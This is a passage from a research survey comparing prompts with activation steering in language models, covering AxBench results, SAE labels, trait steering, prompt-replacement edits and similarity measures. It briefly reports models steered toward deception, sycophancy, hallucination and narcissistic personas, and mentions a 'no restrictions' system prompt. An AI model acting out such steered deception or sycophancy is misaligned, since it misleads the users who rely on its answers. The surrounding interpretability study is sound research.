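| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

A prompt does not act at a particular layer, so its scores differ between a model's two layers only because the labels differ.

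The lowest nonzero score a reply can get is 1, from three ratings of 1. The average of 0.165 under SAE edits therefore means that at least 83% of those replies scored zero. With the prompt on the 9B model, more than half of the replies must have scored above zero.

Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's score fell slightly and the score for difference of means stayed about the same. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, so the gap between prompting and the other two methods may be wider on today's largest models, but two small models are too few to establish a trend.

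AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. Choosing the SAE feature that best separated the example replies, instead of the one with the matching label, improved detection but not steering. The probability of ranking a text with the concept above one without it rose from about 0.70 to 0.92, while the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Guo and colleagues' finding that a feature can predict a behaviour without influencing it would explain this difference.

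### Does the test favour the words?

The judge in AxBench checks for the concept in the feature's label. A prompt names that concept, but an SAE edit changes the feature itself, whose effect may not match the label. For example, Neuronpedia labelled one feature as web development instructions, although it responded to the Dart programming language. If amplifying it made a model write about Dart, the judge might find little about web development and give a low rating, even though the edit was faithful to the feature. A prompt asking for web development instructions could get full marks without involving the feature.

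Wu and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that Neuronpedia's labels often miss high-level concepts and that the SAEs' low scores are partly due to the limits of automatic labelling. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) notes that AxBench uses the same list of concepts for every method, although unsupervised methods generally find different concepts. Its steering test follows AxBench's general approach but adapts the concepts to each method.

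But bad labels cannot explain why the other vectors scored lower than prompting. The difference-of-means and ReFT-r1 vectors came from texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the label, so they targeted the same concept as the prompt and the judge. They still averaged 0.239 and 0.543, against 0.894 for prompting.

Scoring against the label is the right test for a developer who wants the behaviour the label describes, but AxBench leaves out an important comparison for a developer who wants to act on the feature. Anyone could have written a prompt about positive sentiments without training an SAE, and Gemma would have followed it just as well. To show that the finding helped, AxBench would have had to compare prompts based on accurate labels with prompts written without interpretability.

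Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) independently found a similar ranking on easier tasks in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as the beginning of a haiku, that could suit many topics. Interventions on four models, including Llama 3 8B, often made the text less coherent and did worse than simple prompting, and their success varied between features and models. For simple topics, the best interventions used directions tied to individual words in the model's vocabulary, which need no separate labels. SAE features did worse, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute partly to frequent labelling errors.

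### Better features and better labels

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that AxBench chose its SAE features badly. The paper filters them by an output score, which measures a feature's effect on what the model writes, and reports that this nearly triples the steering score. On the leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain, the filtered features score 0.546 and 0.470 on the two layers of Gemma 2 9B. They do better than ReFT-r1 on one layer and worse on the other, and score about half as high as prompting on both. The filter removes the features that are hardest to steer with, which gives SAEs an advantage over methods tested on all 500 concepts.

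*Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, changes the labels too. According to its full title, SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". The paper takes posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looks for features whose activity on a post predicts its tags. It discards tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, then keeps the 50 best matches between features and tags. Each tag becomes the label of its matched feature, and the edit sets that feature to a fixed value.

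Wu and colleagues report that they chose the steering strength separately for each feature in AxBench, although *Steering LLMs?* presents this as another of its changes from AxBench. *Steering LLMs?* does make the choice less noisy, by using 20 instructions per feature instead of ten and averaging over repeated splits of them.

For several forums, the SAE edits on Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference of around 0.6. That is three to four times what Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs on this model. Prompting still scored higher, and its score also rose with the new labels, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than a typical Neuronpedia label. LoRA's score might have risen too, but the paper did not rerun it on the new concepts, so the apparent tie could come partly from an easier test.

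The SAE edits came close to prompting on the concept rating but still fell short on relevance and fluency. For example, when the researchers amplified a feature for alcohol, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking, which earned a score of 1.5. When they amplified a feature for China, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. That reply got 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

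Performance dropped only modestly without the output score. The features that the tags picked out also steered better than random ones with the original Neuronpedia labels, so the new wording was not the only reason for the gain. However, the method did not work on Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers could not steer well with the available SAEs.

The examples in *Steering LLMs?* also show the judge missing related content. When a feature labelled "cavalry" was amplified, Gemma brought a hungry horse into its explanation of the ambiguous sentence "The chicken is ready to eat". The judge rated the response 0 for the concept and 1 on everything else. A concept rating of 1 would have raised the overall score from 0 to 1. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects of the texts more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but the results did not clearly show that the judge favoured one method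 over another.

Trained vectors have come closer to prompting than SAE features have. On the leaderboard, a method called HyperSteer scores 0.742 and 1.091 on the two layers for which it has results, while prompting scores 0.731 and 1.075. Wu, Yu and colleagues, in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, describe their trained vectors, called RePS, as competitive with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that edits whose strength varies from token to token compare favourably with prompts on AxBench, though not on a test with more complex instructions. These results show that activation edits can work about as well as prompts, but they are weaker evidence about interpretability findings, because a vector can be trained to produce a behaviour without anyone first finding the concept inside the model.

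### Personality traits and public figures

AxBench averages over hundreds of unrelated concepts. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompting with editing activations on 50 behaviours in five categories. For each behaviour, they built a difference-of-means vector from five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged the opposite or neutral behaviour, each combined with 20 questions. They added the vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they prompted the model with a single line telling it who it was, followed by the question. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

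| Category | Activation edit | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than the baseline for capital letters.

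Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. They argue that a vector can change how a model talks, but that adding a "Marie Curie vector" does not retrieve the facts of Curie's life. Naming Curie in a prompt does retrieve them, because the model has learned to associate those facts with her name. The explanation is plausible, but they tried only one layer, and a vector for a public figure might work better at another.

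The ratings in the table do not measure the quality of the replies. Across all behaviours, the edits averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, while prompting scored 78.6 and 82.4 on the two models tested. Coherence was 49.3 with the edits and about 88 with prompts. Bas and Novak do not report these figures separately for personality traits, where the edits led by 2.9 points, so it is unclear how much quality was lost there. That lead might well disappear on a measure like AxBench's, which penalises irrelevant or broken text.

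Some of the largest gains from steering were for behaviour that developers usually want to prevent. Steering raised hallucination, the tendency to make things up, by over 60 points more than prompting did, and sycophancy also had one of the largest gains. One possible reason is that safety training makes models less likely to follow instructions to behave badly, while steering doesn't rely on an instruction. If so, steering would have less of an advantage for reducing sycophancy, since safety training wouldn't make the model less likely to follow that instruction.

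The paper is also inconsistent about which Llama model was prompted as a baseline. It is Llama 3.1 8B in the methods section, the same model that the researchers steered, but Llama 2 70B in a figure caption. If the caption is right, some of the differences between prompting and steering could come from using different models.

### From a general aim to a particular word

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested targets at three levels of specificity. Its benchmark covers personality, sentiment and language features, with eight concepts per level in each domain. At the coarsest level, the model should express something general, such as enthusiasm; at the middle level, it should do so in a specified way, such as through celebratory emphasis; and at the finest level, it should use particular words, such as "hooray". A judge rates the concept, the instruction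 and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean.

The table gives Gemma 2 9B's results, averaged over the three domains using the scores in the paper's main table. The averages for the vectors in the paper's text are somewhat lower than those calculated from its main table.

| Method | Coarse | Middle | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
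| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

At the coarsest level, all four methods are practically tied. At the finest level, prompting works as well as it does at the coarsest, but the difference-of-means vector is hardly better than no steering. Increasing the steering strength did not solve the problem. In the examples Xu and colleagues show, the required word often failed to appear even when the edit was strong enough to damage the rest of the text.

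On the other two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vector also matched the plain prompt at the coarsest level, but the prompt with three examples beat both. The examples did not give the prompt an unfair advantage, because each concept had 70 training examples for building a vector.

Xu and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why prompting does so well on AxBench, since labels for SAE features are often narrow. If they are right, AxBench overstates how much worse editing activations is than prompting for a broad behaviour like sycophancy. For such behaviours, a well-chosen vector can plausibly match a simple instruction. For stopping the model from using one particular compliment, the evidence favours an instruction. However, both benchmarks mostly tested adding a concept, which may be easier or harder than removing one.

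### The case for prompting

*Steering LLMs?* remarks that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. A developer who only cares about the result has no reason to discount that advantage. But because of it, a prompt's success may be better evidence about the model's training than about the finding that inspired the prompt.

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, a NeurIPS 2025 position paper by Holtzman and Tan, compares prompting to behavioural science. It rejects the view, held by some researchers, that prompting is a workaround that reveals little about how models work. It argues that changing the input and observing the output is as much an intervention on the model as changing an activation, only at a different level.

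Supporters of prompting draw much of their evidence from the history of the field. For example, researchers used prompts to discover that models solve problems better when they write out their reasoning. They also used prompts to test models on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Models handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, much better than other shifts. Researchers could infer from this, without looking inside a model, that the models had probably learned specific cases from their training text.

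Holtzman and Tan also see an advantage in the imprecision of ordinary language, because a prompt can express an idea that nobody has defined precisely yet, whereas using a vector requires a researcher to commit to an exact direction. They admit the danger that people may assume a word means the same to the model as it does to them. The two meanings can be very different. For example, Hewitt and colleagues found that Gemma used "lack" to mean a single-sentence answer.

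Prompts are brittle, since a small change in wording can change the output drastically. Holtzman and Tan argue that this sensitivity is informative because it shows what a model infers from limited context, but they acknowledge that it also makes models harder to control. The information is useful to a scientist, but it doesn't help a developer who needs the same behaviour every time.

Holtzman and Tan do not think that prompting can replace interpretability. They leave to interpretability questions such as how a small model adds numbers. Researchers studied one such model's internals and worked out that it treated the numbers as rotations around a circle. Holtzman and Tan propose a cycle in which researchers use prompts to reveal a behaviour, use interpretability to find the mechanism behind it, and then try new prompts that the mechanism suggests.

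### The case for activation edits

Activation steering has the worse trade-off overall, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* still considers it useful because its strength is adjustable. A developer who needs a strong effect can turn the strength up and accept the side effects.

Activation edits are useful only within a limited range of strengths. In AxBench, stronger edits always made replies less relevant to the instruction, and in the earlier layers they eventually weakened the concept too. Bas and Novak found that most behaviours peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. They also found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples were and how well it worked, so a developer has to test each vector. For a "vegan" persona, building the vector from more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

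Edits are also useful for checking findings, because testing a feature's label against the model's outputs requires amplifying the feature. *Steering LLMs?* argues that SAE edits are better suited to this kind of research than to production systems, because steering is "controlled damage" to the model.

Shorter edits may reduce the damage. Most of the edits in these comparisons change the activations throughout the reply. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) tests much shorter edits, sometimes at a single token, and finds that they often keep much of the control while better preserving the model's general abilities. The idea comes partly from how prompts work. A prompt occupies only the beginning of the text, but later tokens can keep using it through attention, and they can use an edited activation in the same way.

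## What does an instruction do to a model's activations?

An instruction changes the activations of the tokens that follow it. Researchers can measure that change by subtracting the activations without the instruction from those with it, and so compare a prompt with an activation edit in the same units. The usual steering vector adds the same amount at every token, whereas a prompt strongly affects some tokens and barely affects others. When one question replaces another, a single shift accounts for much of the change in activations, but not for how the model regroups its inputs to answer the new question.

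### Writing a prompt as an edit

*Steer Like the LLM*, which Heyman and Vandeputte presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, treats a prompt as an edit that the model makes to its own activations. To measure this edit for sycophancy, they add a sycophantic instruction to a question and let the model write a reply. They then run the model over the finished reply with and without the instruction, and subtract the activations at each token:

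Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction)

Adding Δᵢ to the unprompted activation at token i gives exactly the prompted one, so any prompt can be written as an activation edit. However, an edit need not correspond to any prompt. Δᵢ depends on the instruction, the question and the reply so far, so a developer has to run the prompt to find it.

Both runs use the same reply, so Δᵢ measures only what the instruction adds beyond its effect through the reply's own words. For example, if a reply opens with "What a wonderful idea", the model will tend to continue in that tone even without the instruction.

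Heyman and Vandeputte calculate this difference in two ways. The accumulated change at a layer is the difference between two complete runs, so it includes the effects of all the layers so far. The local change is what a single layer takes from the instruction. To isolate it, they give the layer the prompted activations of the reply but the unprompted activations of the prompt, so that its attention heads cannot copy anything from the instruction. They subtract the result from the layer's normal output. It follows that

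accumulated change after a layer = local change + the layer's output from the change it received

A layer that takes nothing from the instruction can therefore still enlarge or redirect an effect that began earlier.

In the three models measured, some layers took almost nothing from the instruction except at the first few tokens of the question, and these layers alternated with more active ones. For eight of nine combinations of model and trait, earlier work had chosen to steer with a single vector at the last layer with a large local change or the layer right after it. A likely reason is that the instruction contributes little in later layers, so a vector added there can stand in for nearly everything it contributes.

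### When a prompt would equal a constant steering vector

The accumulated effect of a prompt would equal adding a constant steering vector αv if two assumptions held. The single-direction assumption is that the change at each token, Δᵢ, lies along the same vector v, so Δᵢ = cᵢv. The equal-strength assumption is that cᵢ is the same at every token.

The strength of an instruction's effect varies greatly from token to token, contrary to the equal-strength assumption. Heyman and Vandeputte found this when they plotted the length of Δᵢ at layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B for randomly chosen sycophantic replies, and they saw the same for other traits and models. The effect was stronger at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could still turn out sycophantic or not. This makes sense, because after "I completely" the next word could be "agree" or "disagree", whereas halfway through "wholeheartedly"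 little is left to decide.

Most of the methods compared in the previous section, including difference of means and ReFT-r1, add the same vector at the same strength to every token's activation. Some other methods vary the strength so that every token ends up with about the same component along v. A prompt does neither, since it leaves the activations of many tokens nearly unchanged.

### Learning how strongly to steer each token

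Heyman and Vandeputte's alternative, the Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) model, keeps the single direction but lets the strength vary:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α λ(hᵢ) v

λ(h) = ReLU(w · h + b)

The function λ works like a probe that computes from each activation how much to steer it. If w · h + b is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the edit adds 2αv to the first activation and leaves the second unchanged. Training sets v, w and b, while the developer chooses the overall strength α. The design imitates attention, in which how much an instruction affects a token depends partly on the token's own activation.

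For personality traits, the training data came from 20 questions and five instructions that encourage the trait. The researchers sampled ten replies for each combination, 1,000 in all, and kept those that judges rated as coherent and as showing the trait. They then trained the PSR model in one of two ways. Activation matching minimises the squared difference between the edited activations and the prompted ones. Reply matching makes the prompted replies more likely, without comparing activations. Because the data exclude replies in which the prompt failed, a PSR model can work better than the prompt it copies.

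### Results on personality traits

The table shows how strongly replies expressed a trait, from 0 to 100, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the strength of each edit until the edited model's replies were as coherent as the prompted model's. All the edits in the table except difference of means used activation matching.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
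|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

In single-layer edits, varying the strength by token helped on every model. Editing all the layers helped more, and constant vectors then did about as well as PSR. Assuming equal strength across tokens poorly describes what a prompt does, but an edit based on that assumption can still produce the same behaviour.

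Steering only the first few tokens is a cruder way of varying the strength. *One Token Can Be Enough* compared this with constant, gradually declining and adaptive strengths on five tasks, using OLMo 3 7B. Some of these alternatives controlled the behaviour better on some tasks, but none was consistently better than stopping early on both control and accuracy.

### When one direction is not enough

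PSR did less well on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a script can check, such as writing in lowercase, avoiding commas or answering in a given language. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the instruction.

| Method | Phi 3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer, reply matching | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
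| PSR, one layer, activation matching | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| PSR, one layer, reply matching | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, all layers, reply matching | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompt and one-layer PSR (reply matching) | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the gap between the edited and the prompted activations. Heyman and Vandeputte take this as a sign that an edit along one direction cannot reproduce the prompt's effect for these instructions. They suggest trying edits along several directions next.

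Reply matching gave much better results, even though its training did not require the activations to resemble the prompted ones. So the edit and the prompt can produce the same behaviour through different activations.

Part of PSR's disadvantage comes from the test. Five of the format instructions include a detail such as the number of sections, and a single vector for "use several sections" cannot specify how many. When those five are excluded, the all-layer PSR with reply matching beat prompting on three of the four models.

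Using a prompt and an edit together worked best. Adding the one-layer PSR raised accuracy over the prompt alone by 7 to 24 percentage points. Coherence fell by 6 points on Mistral 7B, from 81.5 to 75.5, and by 0.2 points on Gemma 2 9B. The combination may work better because the prompt supplies details such as the number of sections, while the edit makes the model more likely to comply.

On AxBench, where scores run from 0 to 2, the all-layer PSR with activation matching beat prompting on both layers tested. It scored 0.871 against 0.731 on Gemma 2 2B, and 1.120 against 1.075 on Gemma 2 9B. The gain came from a higher concept rating, while relevance to the instruction fell, from 1.76 to 1.43 on the smaller model. Token-specific strength did not always explain the improvement. On the 9B model, a constant vector at one layer scored 0.903 and the matching PSR scored 0.900.

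Training a PSR model requires a prompt that already works, because the PSR model learns from that prompt's effects.

### How close an edit comes to the prompted state

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured faithfulness to the prompt, meaning how closely an edit reproduces the prompted activations. Their relative error is

error = ‖Δ(prompt) − Δ(edit)‖ / ‖Δ(prompt)‖

where both changes are accumulated up to the layer in question. An error of 0 means that the edit reproduces the prompt's effect exactly. With no edit at all, the error is 1. An error above 1 means that the edit has left the activation further from the prompted state than it was before.

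An edit in exactly the right direction can still have an error above 1. Suppose a prompt changes one token's activation by (4, 3) and the next token's by (0.4, 0.3). A constant edit of average strength adds (2.2, 1.65) to both, so it is off by 2.25 each time. Dividing by the length of the prompt's own effect, which is 5 at the first token and 0.5 at the second, gives errors of 0.45 and 4.5. Their average is about 2.5, much worse than the error of 1 from making no edit.

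In the sycophancy measurements on Llama 3.2 3B, single-layer edits, including the one-layer PSR, have an error above 1 at the layer where they act, but the error falls below 1 in later layers. Ten layers after a constant edit, the strength of its effect begins to vary across tokens much as the prompt's does. Heyman and Vandeputte infer that the later layers partly correct the unnatural change.

The all-layer PSR with activation matching comes closest to the prompt. From layer 10 onwards, its error is clearly lower than that of a differently worded instruction for the same trait, though it was trained to minimise this kind of difference directly.

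Matching a prompt's activations is weak evidence that an edit works the same way as the prompt. The all-layer PSR and the all-layer constant edit both came close to the prompted activations in many layers, yet their vectors had low cosine similarity. To find out what a prompt does at one layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend leaving the prompt in place and replacing only that layer's contribution. This would also be a better starting point for checking whether the prompt acts through a direction that an interpretability finding identified.

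### Turning one question's activations into another's

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied what kind of change in a model's activations corresponds to replacing one prompt with another. They gave a model each of 1,920 stories twice, once with "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?". They then looked for a single mathematical map that turned the activations under one question into those under the other. They used three language models and three models that also take images, with three text and three image datasets.

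The researchers recorded activations at the final token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They compared five types of map. Each type includes the ones above it in the table as special cases.

| Map | Formula | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | Shift all activations by the same amount |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Also turn or mirror the whole set and resize it |
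| Rotation with axis-wise scaling | b + (x − a)QD | Also stretch each axis by its own factor |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Also mix the numbers in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Also bend the set |

Here x is an activation, a and b are vectors, c is a number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D is a diagonal matrix, M is any matrix and g is a small neural network. A translation is the same as adding a steering vector.

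Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each map on four fifths of the stories or images and tested it on the rest, using the score

R² = 1 − ‖X_B − f(X_A)‖² / ‖X_B − X_A‖²

where X_A and X_B hold the activations under the two prompts and f is the map. Leaving the activations alone scores 0, and a perfect map scores 1.

Translation explained more of the change than any other step, especially in early layers. The affine map added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis-wise scaling and nonlinearity added little. This order held for six kinds of prompt pair, including pairs in which the original question was irrelevant, such as "What is the capital of France?". The squared size of the total change grew with depth, from at most about 1% of the activations' own squared size in early layers to between 10% and 100% near the top.

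These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that a prompt's effect varies greatly between tokens, because Heyman and Vandeputte compared different tokens in the same reply, while Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared different stories or images at the same token. A prompt could make nearly the same change at the final prompt token whatever the story, and still affect the tokens of the reply very unevenly.

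### Why a shift cannot regroup the stories

A pure shift leaves the distance between any two activations the same, because

(x + b) − (y + b) = x − y

This matters because answering a question about emotion seems to involve grouping stories by emotion. In a simplified model whose activations have only two numbers, one for topic and one for emotion, four stories might have the following activations.

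| Story | Asked about topic | Asked about emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Happy, about a career | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Sad, about a career | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Happy, about travel | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Sad, about travel | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |

When the question is about topic, the two career stories are 2 apart and the two happy stories are 6 apart. When it is about emotion, those distances are swapped. Shifts and rotations leave all distances unchanged, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor, so none of these can produce the swap. The map has to shrink the number for topic and stretch the number for emotion. Axis-wise scaling is enough here because each concept has its own axis. In a real model, a concept's direction usually runs across many axes, so the map has to mix them, which requires an affine map.

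In the experiments, the activations did regroup in this way, most clearly in the top layers. Axis-wise scaling recovered part of the new grouping, and the affine map was the first to recover nearly all of it. The nonlinear map did better still, but by less than the affine map had improved on axis-wise scaling.

To test the maps, the researchers then ran a model on the original question, replaced the final prompt token's activation at one layer with the mapped version, and let the model answer. A shift alone often changed the answer substantially, and each more flexible map brought the model's behaviour closer to the target.

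In one test, the original question was about the capital of France and the new one was "How many people are in this image?". Without an edit, the image model LLaVA-OneVision answered "Paris". The shift made it answer "two" for every image shown, so the shift apparently conveyed that the answer should be a number, but not which number. With rotation and uniform scaling, the model gave different counts for different images, and five of the seven matched the answers it gave when the researchers inserted the real activation from the new question.

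A shift worked better when the original question was "Are there people in this image?". The model then gave the same count as it did with the real activation for four of the seven images. It failed mainly on images without people, where it still answered "no" rather than "zero". So whether a vector works can depend on what the existing prompt has already led the model to compute.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte describe the effect of prompting as a low-complexity transformation, which understates the complexity of an affine map. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, a shift has 4,096 adjustable values, while an affine map's matrix alone has nearly 17 million. The tests on new stories and images guard against overfitting, but the map still contains far more information than the single direction that a typical interpretability finding provides.

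The maps also only partly generalized to new conditions. In Llama 3 8B, maps fitted to reworded questions about emotion predicted the activations for the original wording almost as well, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, this worked mainly in deeper layers. When the researchers fitted maps on stories and tested them on passages in different writing styles, the shift explained much less of the change in Llama's deeper layers.

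### A similarity measure that misses shifts

Shifts can also lead researchers to underestimate what a prompt does. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared 17 models' activations on the same questions with and without 20 system prompts. They used a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the activations of a question's tokens with and without the system prompt, minus each set's average activation. CKA is 1 if the tokens are arranged the same way relative to each other in both sets.

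Usama and Chang counted a layer as affected if its average CKA fell below 0.95. In 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, prompts that assigned a persona affected 50.3% of layers on average, and formatting prompts affected 44.5%. Safety prompts affected only 7.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.9% for minimal prompts. Yet a probe could identify the category of prompt from the change in activations with at least 85% accuracy at every layer. Usama and Chang conclude that models detect safety prompts but do not deeply act on them.

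The evidence does not support the second half of that conclusion. CKA subtracts the average activation, so if a safety prompt added the same vector to every token, CKA would still be exactly 1. CKA also responds only weakly to small changes, since halving a change cuts its effect on CKA to about a quarter. A safety prompt could therefore have almost no effect on CKA and still steer the model as a steering vector does.

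The same problem affects their comparison of safety prompts with a prompt telling the model that it has no restrictions. The two kinds of prompt produced nearly identical CKA profiles across layers, with an average correlation of 0.997. But CKA measures how much the arrangement of tokens changes, not which way the activations move, so a change toward refusal and an equal change away from it could have the same profile.

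Usama and Chang showed that the layers with low CKA can matter for behaviour. In 16 of the 17 models, restoring the unprompted activations in the five most affected layers changed the amount of code in the replies more than restoring them in the five least affected layers. However, this test measured formatting on ten coding questions, so it doesn't show how safety prompts work.

### The limits of testing one layer and one token

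Cheng and Kriegeskorte's interventions replaced one activation at a time, but a real prompt changes activations at many tokens and layers at once. Even inserting the exact activation from the new prompt leaves the original question in the context, where later tokens can still attend to it. The experiment therefore tests how much of the new prompt's effect can pass through one activation. A failure could mean that the map is wrong, or that the rest of the effect travels through other tokens.

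Testing layers separately can also make each one look less important than it is. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 models instructions such as "state whether or not it can fly", followed by the name of an animal. They saved the activation at the instruction's last token, which was always a full stop or colon. They then ran the model on only a filler token followed by the animal's name, and replaced the filler's activation with the saved one. This raised the rank of the correct answer among the model's possible next tokens, so the saved activation carried information about the task.

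The combined effect of some pairs of layers was much larger than the sum of their separate effects. For the flying question, the best pairs in the smaller model included layers 3 and 7. The pattern was statistically significant across all the models and tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues warn that testing components one at a time can undervalue a component that matters only when another is also active. If editing one layer hardly changes the behaviour, that layer may still play a part in following the instruction.

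Testing one token can mislead in the opposite direction, because a small change at the start of a reply can have lasting effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, editing the activation at only the final prompt token of a request for drug synthesis steps made the model begin with "Sorry" and continue refusing. The edited activation may have kept influencing later tokens through attention, or the word "Sorry" may have been enough to make a refusal the natural continuation. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. A further test could keep "Sorry", restore the original activation and check whether the model still refuses.

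## Could a prompt and an activation edit ever be the same intervention?

Researchers can write any prompt as an activation edit by recording how the prompt changes each activation, as *Steer Like the LLM* does. Whether every edit has an equivalent prompt depends on whether only the model's behaviour has to match or its activations do too. Within limits, examples in a prompt can change behaviour as a steering vector does. But a proof shows that in almost every model, some edits produce activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. Researchers have only begun to study prompts that come close.

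### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that both routes change the same quantity, the model's belief in a concept. This belief is a probability, such as the probability that a narcissistic persona is the right one for the model's answers. A developer can raise it by adding examples to the prompt, each a question with the answer a narcissist would give. Under Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, each example is a piece of evidence. A steering vector changes the prior, which is the probability before any evidence.

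The account is easiest to write in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and positive log-odds mean that the persona is more likely than not. Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

log-odds = b + a·m + γNᵏ

Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, m is the steering strength (α in earlier formulas), and a is how far one unit of strength shifts the log-odds. N is the number of examples, and γ scales their effect. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. This matches earlier experiments on language models, whereas an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give every example the same weight.

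The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis. If a probe can compute the log-odds as a weighted sum of an activation's values, then adding m times the concept direction to the activation raises the log-odds by the same amount for any prompt.

Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds, because √36 = 6. The table shows how steering changes that number and the probability when the prompt contains 16 examples.

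| Steering strength | Examples needed for even odds | Probability with 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 64 | 2% |
| 0 | 36 | 12% |
| 1 | 16 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 88% |

An activation edit of strength 1 replaces 20 of the 36 examples, and one of strength 2 replaces 32. When the behaviour is about as likely as not, a small change in either the strength or the number of examples has a large effect on it.

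### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They showed the model up to 128 examples, then asked whether a statement was something it would say. They measured the probability of the persona's answer at 25 different example counts and 29 steering strengths. For each persona, they left out a few neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted a, b, γ and k to the rest, and predicted the missing results.

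The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples needed to reach even odds. Llama 3.1 70B also had a correlation of 0.98 for the probabilities, although it adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

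The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only made "yes" more likely could not explain these results. However, most of the strengths left out of the fit lay between strengths included in it, so the test is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about strengths far outside the data.

The formula fails at large steering strengths. It predicts near-certainty, but the probability of the persona's answer drifted to 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi 4 mini. The formula also describes averages over 100 random sets of examples, so it may predict the effect of a single prompt less well.

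The prompts in these experiments contained examples, whereas a developer acting on an interpretability finding would more often write an instruction. An instruction to answer like a narcissist might act as one very strong piece of evidence, but this hasn't been tested. In the main experiments, the model also chose between only two answers. Another test had three possible answers and required the model to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news. The correlation there was 0.96.

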